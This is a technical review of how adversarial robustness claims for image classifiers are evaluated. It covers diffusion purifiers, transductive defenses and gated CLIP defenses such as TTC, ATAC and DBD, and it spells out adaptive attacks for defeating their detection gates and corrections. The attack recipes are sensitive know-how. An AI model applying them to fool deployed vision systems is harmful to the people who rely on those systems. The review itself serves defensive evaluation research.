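Lee and Kim tested parts of this advice a year later and made it more specific for diffusion purifiers. They recommend PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack. DiffPure had 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. The gap was larger for Yoon and colleagues' purifier, at 59.53% against 33.48%, and the lower figure independently confirms the 33.7% in the 2022 study. They also recommend computing gradients by backpropagating through the full defense, or through a shorter surrogate process if memory runs out. They found that BPDA can be a poor substitute even outside diffusion.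 DISCO, a purifier that reconstructs images with a different kind of network, had 47.18% robust accuracy under BPDA and 0% under an attack with direct gradients.

The 2022 study acknowledges that it did not produce a standard protocol, and the variety of successful attacks explains why. It did not conclude that test-time defenses cannot work, and still considered adaptation at test time a promising direction. Its re-evaluated figures are upper bounds on the robustness of nine designs, tested mostly on one dataset of small images. Evan Shelhamer, a co-author, had helped invent DENT, a test-time defense that another group was attacking at about the same time.

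### Defenses that learn from a batch of test images

That group was studying transductive defenses, which use the unlabelled test images to update the model before classifying them. A defense of this kind might wait for a batch of images, train on it and then label the whole batch. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the attack as a game. The attacker perturbs every image in a batch, the defender trains a model on the result, and a referee measures that model's accuracy on the same images. If $U'$ is the perturbed batch and $\Gamma(U')$ the model that the defense produces from it, the attacker wants to solve

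$$\max_{U'}\ L\big(\Gamma(U'),\,U'\big).$$

The problem is hard because the batch appears twice. Any change to the images also changes the model that will classify them, through a training run that the attacker usually cannot differentiate. The defender also makes random choices after receiving the images, so the attacker cannot reproduce the final model exactly.

An attacker can attack the current model, let the defense retrain on the perturbed images, attack the new model and repeat, but this can cycle between the same models indefinitely. Suppose retraining always gives one of two models, A or B. Images that fool A cause the defense to switch to B, which classifies them correctly, and images that fool B cause it to switch back to A. An attacker who always targets the latest model will never succeed, even if some images would fool both.

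Chen and colleagues therefore attack all the models produced so far. In one version of their Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA), each round maximises the average loss,

$$U^{(i)}=\arg\max_{U'}\ \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}L\big(F^{(j)},U'\big),\qquad F^{(i+1)}=\Gamma\big(U^{(i)}\big),$$

where $F^{(0)}$ is the starting model. Another version maximises the lowest loss among the models. At the end, the attacker keeps the batch that did the most damage to the model trained on it.

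The nine defenses in the study include RMC, DENT and DANN. RMC retrains the model for each test image on similar examples from an adversarial training set. DENT adjusts a small set of weights in the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. DANN, a method for adapting a model to a new kind of data, trains a new network on both the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The transferred attack is AutoAttack, computed on a static model.

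| Defense | Static model | Defended, transferred attack | Defended, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary classifier | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained classifier | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, one of seven classifiers | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Transductive adversarial training | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

The first four rows closely resemble the 2022 results. RMC made an adversarially trained classifier less robust, and both RMC and DANN added only a little robustness to an ordinary one. Attacking several models at once worked better against DANN than attacking the latest model alone, which left it at 54.0%.

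A simpler attack was enough against DENT. For the classifier in the table, AutoAttack run directly on the defended model had left accuracy at 80.1%, 22.8 points above the static model. Plain PGD on the static model, with a loss that favours confident errors, reduced this to 58.4%, and GMSA did no better. Across all seven classifiers, DENT's accuracy under the strongest attack ranged from 0.6 points below the static model's to 2.4 points above it. These tests also favoured the defender, because the images arrived in their natural order. Chen and colleagues say that an attacker who can collect many images and choose which ones to send together can break DENT completely.

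Transductive adversarial training, in the last row, is the exception. It retrains the model adversarially, with new random choices, after the attacker has submitted the images. To prepare for this, the attacker trained ten such models and looked for perturbations that fooled them, but the defense still kept a gain of 8.8 points, which Chen and colleagues found surprising.

Much of the gain probably comes from keeping the new weights secret. The 45.3% is for an attacker who has the model's weights, while the 54.1% is for one who has to transfer perturbations to a model that has not been trained yet. Any adversarially trained model would benefit from secret weights while they stayed secret. The defense also requires a full adversarial training run for each batch, and an attacker with more than ten practice models might do better.

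### Test-time defenses since 2022

Independent researchers have since re-tested several more test-time defenses, and none proved more robust than a good adversarially trained model. DiffPure has received the most scrutiny. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites a further re-evaluation that measured its robust accuracy at 45.83%. The standard for comparison has also risen. The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 was a static model with 73.71% robust accuracy, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

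The leaderboard still excludes most test-time defenses. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that features such as optimisation loops often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They make an exception for defenses with provable guarantees. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and rank each model by its lowest known robust accuracy.

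SODEF is the only one of the nine defenses on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. The rules do not exclude it because it solves a differential equation instead of running an optimisation loop. Its AutoAttack accuracy of 71.28% would have placed it fourth, but RobustBench uses the 64.20% from the 2022 study and ranks it sixteenth, below its own static model, which is eleventh. RobustBench also replaces the AutoAttack figure for one of the thirteen defenses from 2020, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and lists its accuracy as 7.40% instead of 18.50%.

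*TARO*, the diffusion purifier from 2026, would easily beat the best static model if its figures are accurate. It repeatedly moves the image towards a combination of denoised versions made at different noise levels. *TARO* reports 88.27% robust accuracy for the version with two noise levels, using an ordinary classifier that scores 0% on its own. That test used PGD with an approximate gradient. When AutoAttack differentiated through the full purifier, accuracy fell to 71.09%. A variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations scored 87.50% under the same AutoAttack test. With only 128 images, the 95% intervals for the two AutoAttack results are about ±8 and ±6 points, respectively.

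The second test may also have been weaker than it looks. The variant kept 87.50% accuracy under AutoAttack with the full gradient, slightly more than the 86.91% it kept under PGD with the approximate gradient. An earlier purifier of the same type, Score-Opt, had 74.22% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.96% under PGD, although the settings may have differed. Lee and Kim had already found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against purifiers, so an independent evaluation should start with PGD, using the full gradient and many noise samples.

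A proof of robustness would not depend on the choice of attack. In randomized smoothing, a model classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change a sufficiently clear result. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), which Shelhamer also co-wrote, extends the theorem to models that adapt to each input over several steps, for example by masking parts of the image. On ImageNet, adaptation raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary randomized smoothing.

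## Defenses that decide when to intervene

A defense that alters every image also alters clean ones, and this usually lowers accuracy on them. To limit the damage, many CLIP defenses first measure something about the image and intervene only if the result falls on the suspicious side of a threshold. The measurement and threshold together form a gate. Let $s(x)$ be a score that is positive when the defense intervenes, $f$ the static model and $c$ the model with the correction applied. The defended model is then

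$$F(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if } s(x)\le 0\\ c(x)&\text{if } s(x)>0.\end{cases}$$

An attacker can succeed by evading the gate, which decides when to intervene, or by finding an input that the correction fails to fix. Undefended CLIP has an adversarial example close to almost every image, so the gate has to catch all of these examples, and the correction has to work on every input the gate catches.

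### Test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack (TTC) begins by adding random noise $n$ to the image, drawn uniformly between $-4/255$ and $4/255$ for each pixel value. It then measures how far CLIP's image embedding $\phi$ moves, relative to its length:

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

Xing and colleagues found that weak noise moves PGD-attacked images less than clean images, an effect they call false stability. The gate therefore intervenes when $\tau$ is below 0.2.

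The correction is a PGD attack that needs no label, because it searches for a perturbation of up to 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started. TTC takes two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255, although a real defender would not know the attacker's budget. The final correction is a weighted average of the perturbations after each step, with about 87% of the weight on the last one. If the gate does not intervene, TTC classifies the image with the random noise still added.

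The threshold trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. These averages are over 16 datasets, and the attack is ten steps of PGD at 1/255, computed on undefended CLIP.

| Threshold | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% |
| 0.1 | 18.14% | 61.46% |
| 0.2 (default) | 39.17% | 59.75% |
| 0.3 | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.4 | 44.52% | 47.75% |

At a threshold of 0.05, the gate rarely intervenes, so TTC does little more than add noise. Noise alone gives 3.86% robust accuracy. An attacker who can keep $\tau$ above 0.2 would also reduce the default version to doing little more than adding noise.

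No single threshold suits every dataset. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with TTC is 81.18%, the same as with random noise alone, so the gate probably left nearly all clean images uncorrected. Doubling the threshold raised robust accuracy from 28.75% to 52.36%, so the gate had also missed many attacked images. On ImageNet, even the default threshold lowers clean accuracy from 59.69% to 49.39%, and with five correction steps it falls to 34.00%.

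Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a first-order approximation. If $J(x)$ is the encoder's Jacobian, the embedding moves by about $J(x)n$. For independent uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$,

$$\mathbb E\,\|J(x)n\|^2=\frac{r^2}{3}\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}(x)^2 ,$$

so the gate roughly measures the encoder's average steepness around the image. They argue that PGD follows the direction in which the encoder responds most strongly, and that random noise has only a tiny component in this direction. This does not establish the result, because noise also has only a tiny component in any one direction around a clean image. The encoder would have to be less steep overall at the attacked image, and nothing in the argument requires that. The evidence for false stability is therefore the measured drift, which Xing and colleagues averaged over 100 images from each dataset. It describes the images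 that PGD happens to find when it maximises the classification loss.

### ATAC

Su and Balogh's defense, ATAC, leaves the pixels alone and corrects the embedding. It makes five altered copies, or views, of the image: a horizontal flip and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. For each view $x_i$ it computes a drift vector, and then the average of all five:

$$d_i=\phi(x)-\phi(x_i),\qquad \bar d=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i .$$

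The gate measures how well the drift vectors agree in direction,

$$\tau(x)=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i,\bar d),$$

and intervenes when $\tau$ exceeds 0.85. Even five mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length would score 0.45, because each contributes to the average. If all pairs of vectors have the same cosine similarity, the threshold corresponds to a similarity of about 0.65.

A flip or rotation should partly undo an adversarial perturbation, so that every view moves back towards the true class, whereas the views of a clean image should scatter. Su and Balogh report that $\tau$ separates clean images from PGD images almost perfectly. In an ablation on five datasets, replacing the usual views with five random changes of colour reduced ATAC's robust accuracy from 76.63% to 2.74%.

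After the gate intervenes, the published formula for the corrected embedding is

$$\phi^*=\phi(x)+\alpha\bar d,\qquad \alpha=7.$$

This sign appears to be wrong. The vector $\bar d$ points from the views towards the submitted image, so adding it moves the embedding further from the views. Suppose the text embedding for "dog" is $(1,0)$ and the one for "cat" is $(0,1)$. An attacked picture of a dog has the embedding $(0.6,0.8)$, which CLIP classifies as a cat, and its views average $(0.7,0.7)$. Then $\bar d=(-0.1,0.1)$. The published formula adds $7\bar d$ and gives $(-0.1,1.5)$, which CLIP classifies as a cat by a wider margin. Subtracting $7\bar d$ gives $(1.3,0.1)$, which CLIP correctly classifies as a dog.

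The formula has the same signs in all three versions of the paper, the latest from April 2026, and in the pseudocode for the adaptive attack. Su and Balogh's description of the method supports subtraction, as does *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, an ICLR 2026 paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues on a related defense. It reports that adversarial images shift in one dominant direction when transformed, and calls this shift itself the "Defense Direction". The code may well use the correct sign, but anyone attacking ATAC should check it, because an attack built from the printed formula could optimise against a correction that the defense never makes.

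### Avoiding the gate or triggering it

An attacker can keep the gate from intervening and fool the static model, or let it intervene and fool the corrected one. Su and Balogh call these the Avoid and Lure strategies. Each combines a classification loss with the gate's score:

$$\text{Avoid:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\, s(x+\delta)$$

$$\text{Lure:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(c(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\, s(x+\delta)$$

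The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attack weighs the gate. The score is $s=\tau-0.85$ for ATAC and $s=0.2-\tau$ for TTC, which intervenes when drift is low. TTC's drift depends on a random draw, so an attacker should average it over many draws. The attacker should also aim well past the threshold, because an image right at the threshold will trigger the gate on some runs and not on others.

The decision itself is a step function with no useful derivative. Su and Balogh replace it during the attack with a sigmoid,

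$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40\,s(x)}},$$

and multiply the correction by $g$. At $\tau=0.90$, ATAC's correction then has 88% of its full strength, and at 0.80 it has 12%. Far from the threshold the sigmoid is flat too. At $\tau=0.5$ its slope is only about 0.00003, but the separate term $\lambda s$ still gives the attack a direction.

Everything else in ATAC is easy to differentiate, because the flips and rotations are fixed transformations and the correction is simple arithmetic on embeddings. The Lure attack can therefore treat the defense as an ordinary classifier that takes six versions of each image as input.

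TTC is harder because its correction is an optimisation loop. Xing and colleagues sketch an adaptive attack in an appendix that approximates the loop with a single step:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\Big(f\big(x'+\delta_0+\eta\,\nabla_{\delta_0}\|\phi(x'+\delta_0)-\phi(x')\|\big),\,y\Big),\qquad x'=x+\delta,$$

where $\delta_0$ is random noise and $\eta$ a step size. The formula contains no gate, so it assumes that TTC always intervenes. Its exact gradient also requires second derivatives of the encoder. Xing and colleagues say that this attack may break the defense, but they report no results for it.

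Su and Balogh's version includes the gate and uses a signed step for the counterattack. A signed step has no useful derivative, so the attack in effect treats the counterattack as a fixed perturbation, as BPDA with the identity does.

### Conflicting losses

The Avoid attack's two terms conflict, which makes it difficult even though it only has to fool undefended CLIP. Raising the classification loss moves the embedding far from the true class. The views then move back together, and their agreement triggers the gate.

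Another of Su and Balogh's experiments shows that an attack can be less effective against ATAC if it continues after CLIP misclassifies the image. When they stopped PGD at the first misclassification, without using any information about ATAC, robust accuracy over six datasets fell from 81.36% to 54.13%. They attribute the fall to the smaller shift in the embedding, which makes the drift vectors less consistent.

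A fixed $\lambda$ handles this conflict poorly because the two terms have very different scales. CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by 100, so once a wrong class is well ahead, widening its lead by 0.0015 in cosine similarity raises the cross-entropy by 0.15. At $\lambda=1$, the value Su and Balogh used, lowering ATAC's $\tau$ from 1.00 to the threshold of 0.85 improves the attack's objective by the same amount. At that setting, the $\tau$ term does little to steer the attack away from the gate.

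The balance also changes during the attack. If one wrong class dominates the others, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to its lead over the correct class is $100(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The slope is 1 when $p_y$ is 99% and close to 100 once the model confidently misclassifies the input. The gate term therefore has the most influence at the start, when the attacker should focus on the label, and the least at the end, when the attacker could focus on the gate.

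Adding the gradients can fail. Suppose, for example, that the classification loss has the gradient $g_L=(3,1)$ and that the gradient for avoiding the gate is $g_A=(-2,1)$. Their sum is $(1,2)$. A small step in this direction raises the classification loss but makes no progress on the gate, because $(-2)\cdot1+1\cdot2=0$. A signed step, $(1,1)$, moves the gate's score in the wrong direction.

In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two alternatives for attacks that have to fool a classifier and evade a detector at once. One works on a single goal at each step:

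```
if the static model is still right:   step along g_L
otherwise:                            step along g_A
```

This needs no $\lambda$, and it stops raising the classification loss when further increases would only make the gate harder to avoid. If a step against the gate restores the correct label, the next step targets the label again.

The other alternative removes the conflicting part of a gradient:

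$$g_A^{\perp}=g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_L}{\|g_L\|^2}\,g_L .$$

In the example, $g_A^{\perp}=(-0.5,1.5)$ is perpendicular to $g_L$, so a small step along it improves the gate term without changing the classification loss. Taking the sign of each component gives $(-1,1)$, which is no longer perpendicular to $g_L$ and lowers the classification loss by 2 per unit of step size. Under an l-infinity budget, it is therefore safer to take the unsigned step and then project the result back into the budget.

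The goals of the Lure attack conflict less, because a large embedding shift helps trigger the gate. The attacker still has to find a shift that the correction does not reverse.

### Results for ATAC and TTC

Su and Balogh tested both strategies on both defenses at 4/255, with ten steps per attack. The "Oblivious" columns give results for PGD computed on undefended CLIP. All figures are robust accuracies.

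| Dataset | ATAC: Oblivious | ATAC: Lure | ATAC: Avoid | TTC: Oblivious | TTC: Lure | TTC: Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.27% | 5.83% | 11.25% | 9.06% | 0.83% | 1.67% |
| Caltech256 | 90.86% | 15.83% | 47.50% | 27.25% | 4.58% | 8.75% |
| OxfordPets | 87.46% | 10.83% | 45.83% | 24.64% | 0.00% | 1.67% |
| StanfordCars | 70.80% | 4.17% | 18.33% | 12.84% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| EuroSAT | 66.57% | 6.25% | 9.17% | 13.57% | 0.83% | 1.67% |
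| DTD | 76.06% | 3.33% | 15.42% | 11.40% | 0.42% | 0.83% |
| Mean of the six | 79.67% | 7.71% | 24.58% | 16.46% | 1.11% | 2.43% |

The averages in the bottom row are recalculated because the published ones do not match the figures for the individual datasets. Su and Balogh give ATAC's averages as 76.67%, 7.21% and 24.25%, and TTC's as 16.46%, 1.28% and 2.78%. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

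The Lure attack reduces ATAC's robust accuracy by about nine tenths, to 7.71%. This is still an apparent gain over undefended CLIP, which has essentially no robust accuracy on these datasets under the oblivious attack. Su and Balogh describe the remaining accuracy as nontrivial robustness and note that ATAC retains more than TTC.

The attacks were weak, though. They used only ten steps from a single random start with one fixed $\lambda$, and ATAC is fast enough to allow a much longer search. Su and Balogh also report the two strategies separately, so accuracy could be lower still if each image were scored on the worse of the two.

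The results for the Avoid attack look especially unreliable as a measure of ATAC's gate. On Caltech256, the attack left accuracy at 47.50%, three times as high as the Lure attack did. A good gate would explain this only if almost half of the images had no adversarial example that avoids triggering it. Poor balance between the two losses is a simpler explanation, and alternating or projected gradients would test that explanation. Su and Balogh attribute the attack's difficulty to the conflict between raising the loss and keeping the drift vectors inconsistent.

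The paper doesn't report the number of test images. Every figure for the adaptive attacks is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset, or perhaps three runs on 80. With 240 images, the 95% interval for a single dataset is up to about ±6 points. ATAC's drop is far larger than that, but a difference such as the one between 9.17% and 6.25% on EuroSAT is too small to be meaningful.

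The comparison with TTC has another weakness. Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget and a noise level of 2/255 for the adaptive test, but the oblivious figures come from their main experiment, which used a budget of 4/255 and five counterattack steps. Part of TTC's fall from 16.46% could therefore come from the different settings. Both tests should use the same defense, with the same settings, to isolate the effect of the attack.

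### CLIP-MAD

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, presented at ICML 2026, extends the criticism to six recent CLIP defenses. Each defense decides whether to keep or change the static model's prediction based on a measurement that supposedly differs between clean and adversarial images. The paper reports that basic adaptive attacks defeat all six defenses and that their published robustness was substantially overestimated.

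The paper identifies this assumption as the fundamental weakness and introduces an attack that targets it, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference). The attack makes adversarial images more varied, so they no longer all have the measurements the defense relies on. It takes relatively little compute because it does not need full gradients through the defense, and it can be combined with existing attacks. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a range of test-time defenses.

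The criticism of the assumption is sound, because the attacker chooses the adversarial images and they therefore have no fixed distribution. A defender can sample clean images to learn what its measurements look like on them, since the attacker does not control that distribution. But if a gate separates clean images from PGD images almost perfectly, that result covers only one attack with one loss. Just stopping that attack early made a large difference to ATAC.

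It is less clear whether the gate is the main weakness. The Lure attack, which rewards triggering the gate, hurt ATAC more than the Avoid attack did. This suggests that ATAC's correction would fail on many images even if its gate triggered on every attacked image. But the Avoid attack was probably poorly tuned, so the comparison cannot establish whether the gate or the correction is weaker.

An evaluator can test whether the gate or the correction is failing by forcing the gate to intervene on every image and attacking the correction alone. If robust accuracy is low, a better gate cannot make the defense robust, provided that the successful perturbations also trigger the real gate. If robust accuracy is high, the evaluator can concentrate on finding perturbations that don't trigger the gate. In both cases, the evaluator has to test the final images on the original defense, with its hard threshold.

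### Attempts at better gates

Other researchers have also criticised existing gates, but mostly for making mistakes on ordinary attacks. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (CVPR 2026) criticises TTC for making an all-or-nothing decision from random noise, which cannot adapt to how badly an image has been corrupted. It replaces TTC's single view with several and adapts the counterattack. *TTP*, also from CVPR 2026, argues that existing test-time methods do not reliably distinguish clean from adversarial inputs. It pads the image to detect an attack and adapts the model only if it finds one.

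More accurate detection can improve clean accuracy. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a new detector-based defense alongside TTC and the prompt-tuning defense R-TPT. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 68.1% for undefended CLIP, 65.9% for the new defense and 54.7% for TTC. Robust accuracy was 60.7% for the new defense and 35.8% for TTC. On CIFAR-10, the new defense lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 53.7%, well below R-TPT's 82.1%, so a detector that leaves clean images alone does not guarantee that the defense repairs attacked ones.

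*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) challenges TTC's gate most directly. It measures the same kind of embedding drift while gradually increasing the noise. Under weak noise, adversarial images drifted slightly less than clean ones, as Xing and colleagues had found. Under stronger noise, adversarial images drifted much more than clean ones. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise, and strong geometric and photometric changes also made adversarial images drift more.

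Malik and colleagues explain this by proposing that PGD moves an image's embedding into a small, fragile region. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise pushes it back towards the embeddings of clean images. The embedding of a clean image lies in a broad region, where noise has a more gradual effect. In adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the difference between clean and attacked images largely disappears, which fits the idea that the gate detects fragile regions of an undefended encoder.

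Their high-noise drift gate therefore uses the opposite rule to TTC's. It adds strong noise, intervenes if the drift is high, and otherwise leaves CLIP's prediction unchanged. The gate works with several existing corrections, including AOM, which moves the embedding towards the average embedding of several noisy copies of the image. The simplest correction adds random noise of up to 48/255, twelve times the attacker's budget. The table gives the mean of clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255, averaged over eight fine-grained datasets.

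| Correction | Original method | With the high-noise gate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise at 48/255 | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| TTC | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| AOM | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| R-TPT | 68.8% | 73.2% |

On ImageNet and four variants of it, the gate raised TTC's score from 56.1% to 66.2% and AOM's from 62.1% to 67.6%.

An average of clean and robust accuracy doesn't show which of the two improved. Random noise alone has no gate and alters every image. Adding a gate can help only on clean images and on the very few attacked images that CLIP would have classified correctly without a correction, so the 3.6-point gain must come almost entirely from clean images. TTC already had a gate, so replacing it could improve both clean and robust accuracy.

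The attack behind these results maximised the loss on CLIP's own class scores, so it was oblivious to the gate. Malik and colleagues also checked that the drift pattern held for other budgets and for attacks that target the image encoder's features instead of the class scores. These checks show that the gate detects several standard attacks, but none of those attacks has any reason to keep the drift low. An adaptive attacker would add such a reason:

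$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_n\big\|\phi(x+\delta+n)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\| .$$

The expectation needs many noise samples, but every operation is differentiable.

Such an attacker might only need to move the image just across the boundary between two classes, rather than find a wrong embedding that withstands strong noise. An embedding that has barely moved should drift about as much under noise as the clean one did, and CLIP's margins are narrow enough that a small move works for many images. A hundred steps of PGD instead push the image as far as the budget allows. Early-stopped PGD is therefore a low-compute first test for a high-noise gate, before trying an attack with alternating gradients.

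*ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which introduces another test-time defense, attacks only images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. Otherwise, the defense could correct an image that CLIP misclassifies even without an attack, and the evaluation would count that image as robust.

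## Signs that a CLIP robustness figure is too high

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so no classifier can be more accurate under the worst allowed perturbation than on clean images. Papers on several CLIP defenses nevertheless report higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, sometimes by tens of points. Such a result shows that the attack failed, and a reader can spot it in the published tables without running any code.

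### The standard diagnostics

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of masked gradients in 2018, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* expanded the list into a general checklist a year later. The main signs are all comparisons between attacks whose results should come in a known order.

| Sign | Why it points to a failed attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Small steps can follow a curved loss surface that a single large step misses |
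| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has the same information and the gradients as well |
| Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows | Every perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one |
| An attack with no budget limit fails | The attacker could replace the image with any other image |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The search has not converged, so the current figure is still too high |
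| An adaptive attack is no stronger than an oblivious one | The adaptive attacker could submit the oblivious attacker's images |

The one-step comparison is weaker evidence than most of the others, because PGD can also lose to a single step if its step size is badly chosen. The comparison between budgets needs no assumptions about the model. With the true robust accuracy $R^*$ and the measured accuracy $R_A$ written as functions of the budget,

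$$R^*(\epsilon_2)\ \le\ R^*(\epsilon_1)\ \le\ R_A(\epsilon_1)\qquad\text{whenever }\epsilon_1\le\epsilon_2 .$$

A result at a small budget is therefore also an upper bound at every larger budget. Clean accuracy is the case $\epsilon_1=0$.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues (2022) developed six automatic tests that examine the attack itself as well as its final score. The tests detect missing gradients, predictions that change erratically near the image, and a loss that is still rising when the attack ends. They also detect attacks that find an adversarial example but return a different image, attacks that work on the model used to compute them but not on the real defense, and attacks that fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

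### Higher accuracy under attack

In Su and Balogh's tests, ATAC was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones for all 13 datasets. DBD, the defense introduced in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, corrects the embedding in a similar way but uses 31 altered copies of the image instead of five. It keeps the 16 copies that CLIP classifies most confidently and averages the displacements from the submitted image's embedding to theirs. If the individual displacements agree in direction, DBD moves the embedding by 2.5 times the average displacement. The attacks in the table are PGD at 4/255, computed on undefended CLIP.

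| Defense and dataset | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC, CIFAR-10 | 79.4% | 91.8% |
| ATAC, Country211 | 16.5% | 65.6% |
| ATAC, mean of 13 datasets | 60.2% | 80.9% |
| DBD, Caltech101 | 90.4% | 98.8% |
| DBD, ImageNet-A | 52.1% | 98.9% |

The Caltech101 result comes from Jang and colleagues, who ran DBD to compare it with their own defense. The original DBD paper reports similar figures of 93.8% and 99.0%. The gap is larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

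The Country211 task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. Undefended CLIP classifies 15.3% of clean images correctly. Accuracy appears to quadruple when the images are attacked to cause mistakes and then defended, even though the defense has no information about geography beyond CLIP's own. The extra information must come from the attack, because it is the only step that uses the correct labels.

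A robustness figure is also too high if accuracy rises when the attack is given a larger budget. ATAC's average accuracy over the 13 datasets was 60.0% under PGD at 1/255 and 80.9% at 4/255. Every image produced by the 1/255 attack is also allowed at 4/255, so the true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 60.0%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, ATAC's accuracy on six datasets rose from 55.3% to 78.6% between the same two budgets.

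### How an untargeted attack reveals the label

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, which pushes the embedding away from that class. A defense that can estimate the direction of this push can reverse it. If the defense moves the embedding back further than the attack moved it, the embedding ends up closer to the correct class than it was before the attack.

In a two-dimensional example, the text embedding for "tulip" is $(1,0)$ and the one for "rose" is $(0,1)$. CLIP chooses the class with the larger coordinate, so it classifies an image with embedding $(0.6,\,0.8)$ as a rose. The attack subtracts 0.4 from the coordinate of the class that the attacker was told is correct and adds 0.4 to the other. Altering the attacked image removes half of this shift. The defense measures the displacement from the attacked embedding to the embeddings of the altered copies, then moves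 the attacked embedding three times that far in the same direction.

| Correct label given to the attacker | After the attack | Average of altered copies | After the correction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulip | (0.2, 1.2) | (0.4, 1.0) | (0.8, 0.6) | Tulip |
| Rose | (1.0, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 1.0) | Rose |

Both rows start from the same picture, and the defended model outputs whichever label the attacker was given. Moving the embedding by twice the displacement would restore the clean embedding exactly, and CLIP would again classify the picture as a rose. The third multiple moves it past that point, toward the label the attacker was given, which is how accuracy on attacked images can exceed accuracy on clean ones.

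With more classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the embedding $z$ is, ignoring normalisation,

$$\nabla_z L=\frac1\tau\Big(\sum_k p_k t_k-t_y\Big),$$

where $t_k$ is the text embedding of class $k$, $p_k$ its probability, $y$ the correct class and $\tau$ the temperature. The term $-t_y$ remains at full strength even when the model is confidently wrong. PGD therefore keeps pushing away from the correct class until it runs out of steps or budget, and a longer attack can make the label easier to recover.

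The experiments with DBD closely match this account. Of the images that CLIP misclassified when they were clean, DBD classified between 84.6% and 95.8% correctly after the attack, depending on the dataset. It moved the embedding in nearly the direction of the clean embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the two directions. DBD had to overshoot to reach high accuracy under attack, which rose from 34.8% with the plain average of the altered copies to 92.1% when it moved the embedding 2.5 times as far.

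Jang and colleagues provide independent evidence that the shift is easy to estimate. They measured how many directions are needed to account for 90% of the differences between an image's embedding and those of its altered copies. On one CLIP model, the average was 8.6 for clean images and 1.5 for attacked ones.

They also tested DBD on TeCoA, an adversarially trained version of CLIP. DBD's accuracy on Caltech101 was then 70.9% on clean images and 60.9% on attacked ones, so the anomaly disappeared. They kept DBD's original threshold and suggest that adversarial training changes the geometry that the threshold depends on. The leak may also be smaller, because adversarial training limits how far an attack can move the embedding.

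Su and Balogh, who proposed ATAC, attribute the leak to untargeted attacks taking the easiest path away from the correct class, which leaves a direction that ATAC can reverse. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, which introduced DBD, similarly explains that attacks guided by the true label inadvertently reveal it, but presents this as a strength and describes DBD as genuinely correcting CLIP's errors. However, these corrections depend on the attacker's cooperation. An attacker who wants CLIP to make mistakes has no reason to attack an image that it already misclassifies, and can choose a different objective for the rest.

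### ATAC's control experiments

Su and Balogh tested their explanation by changing how much the attack reveals. They used 4,000 test images from each of six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy averages about 58%.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD at 4/255, stopped at the first error | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Label-free attack | 10.0% | 37.5% |
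| Targeted attack | 0.2% | 35.4% |

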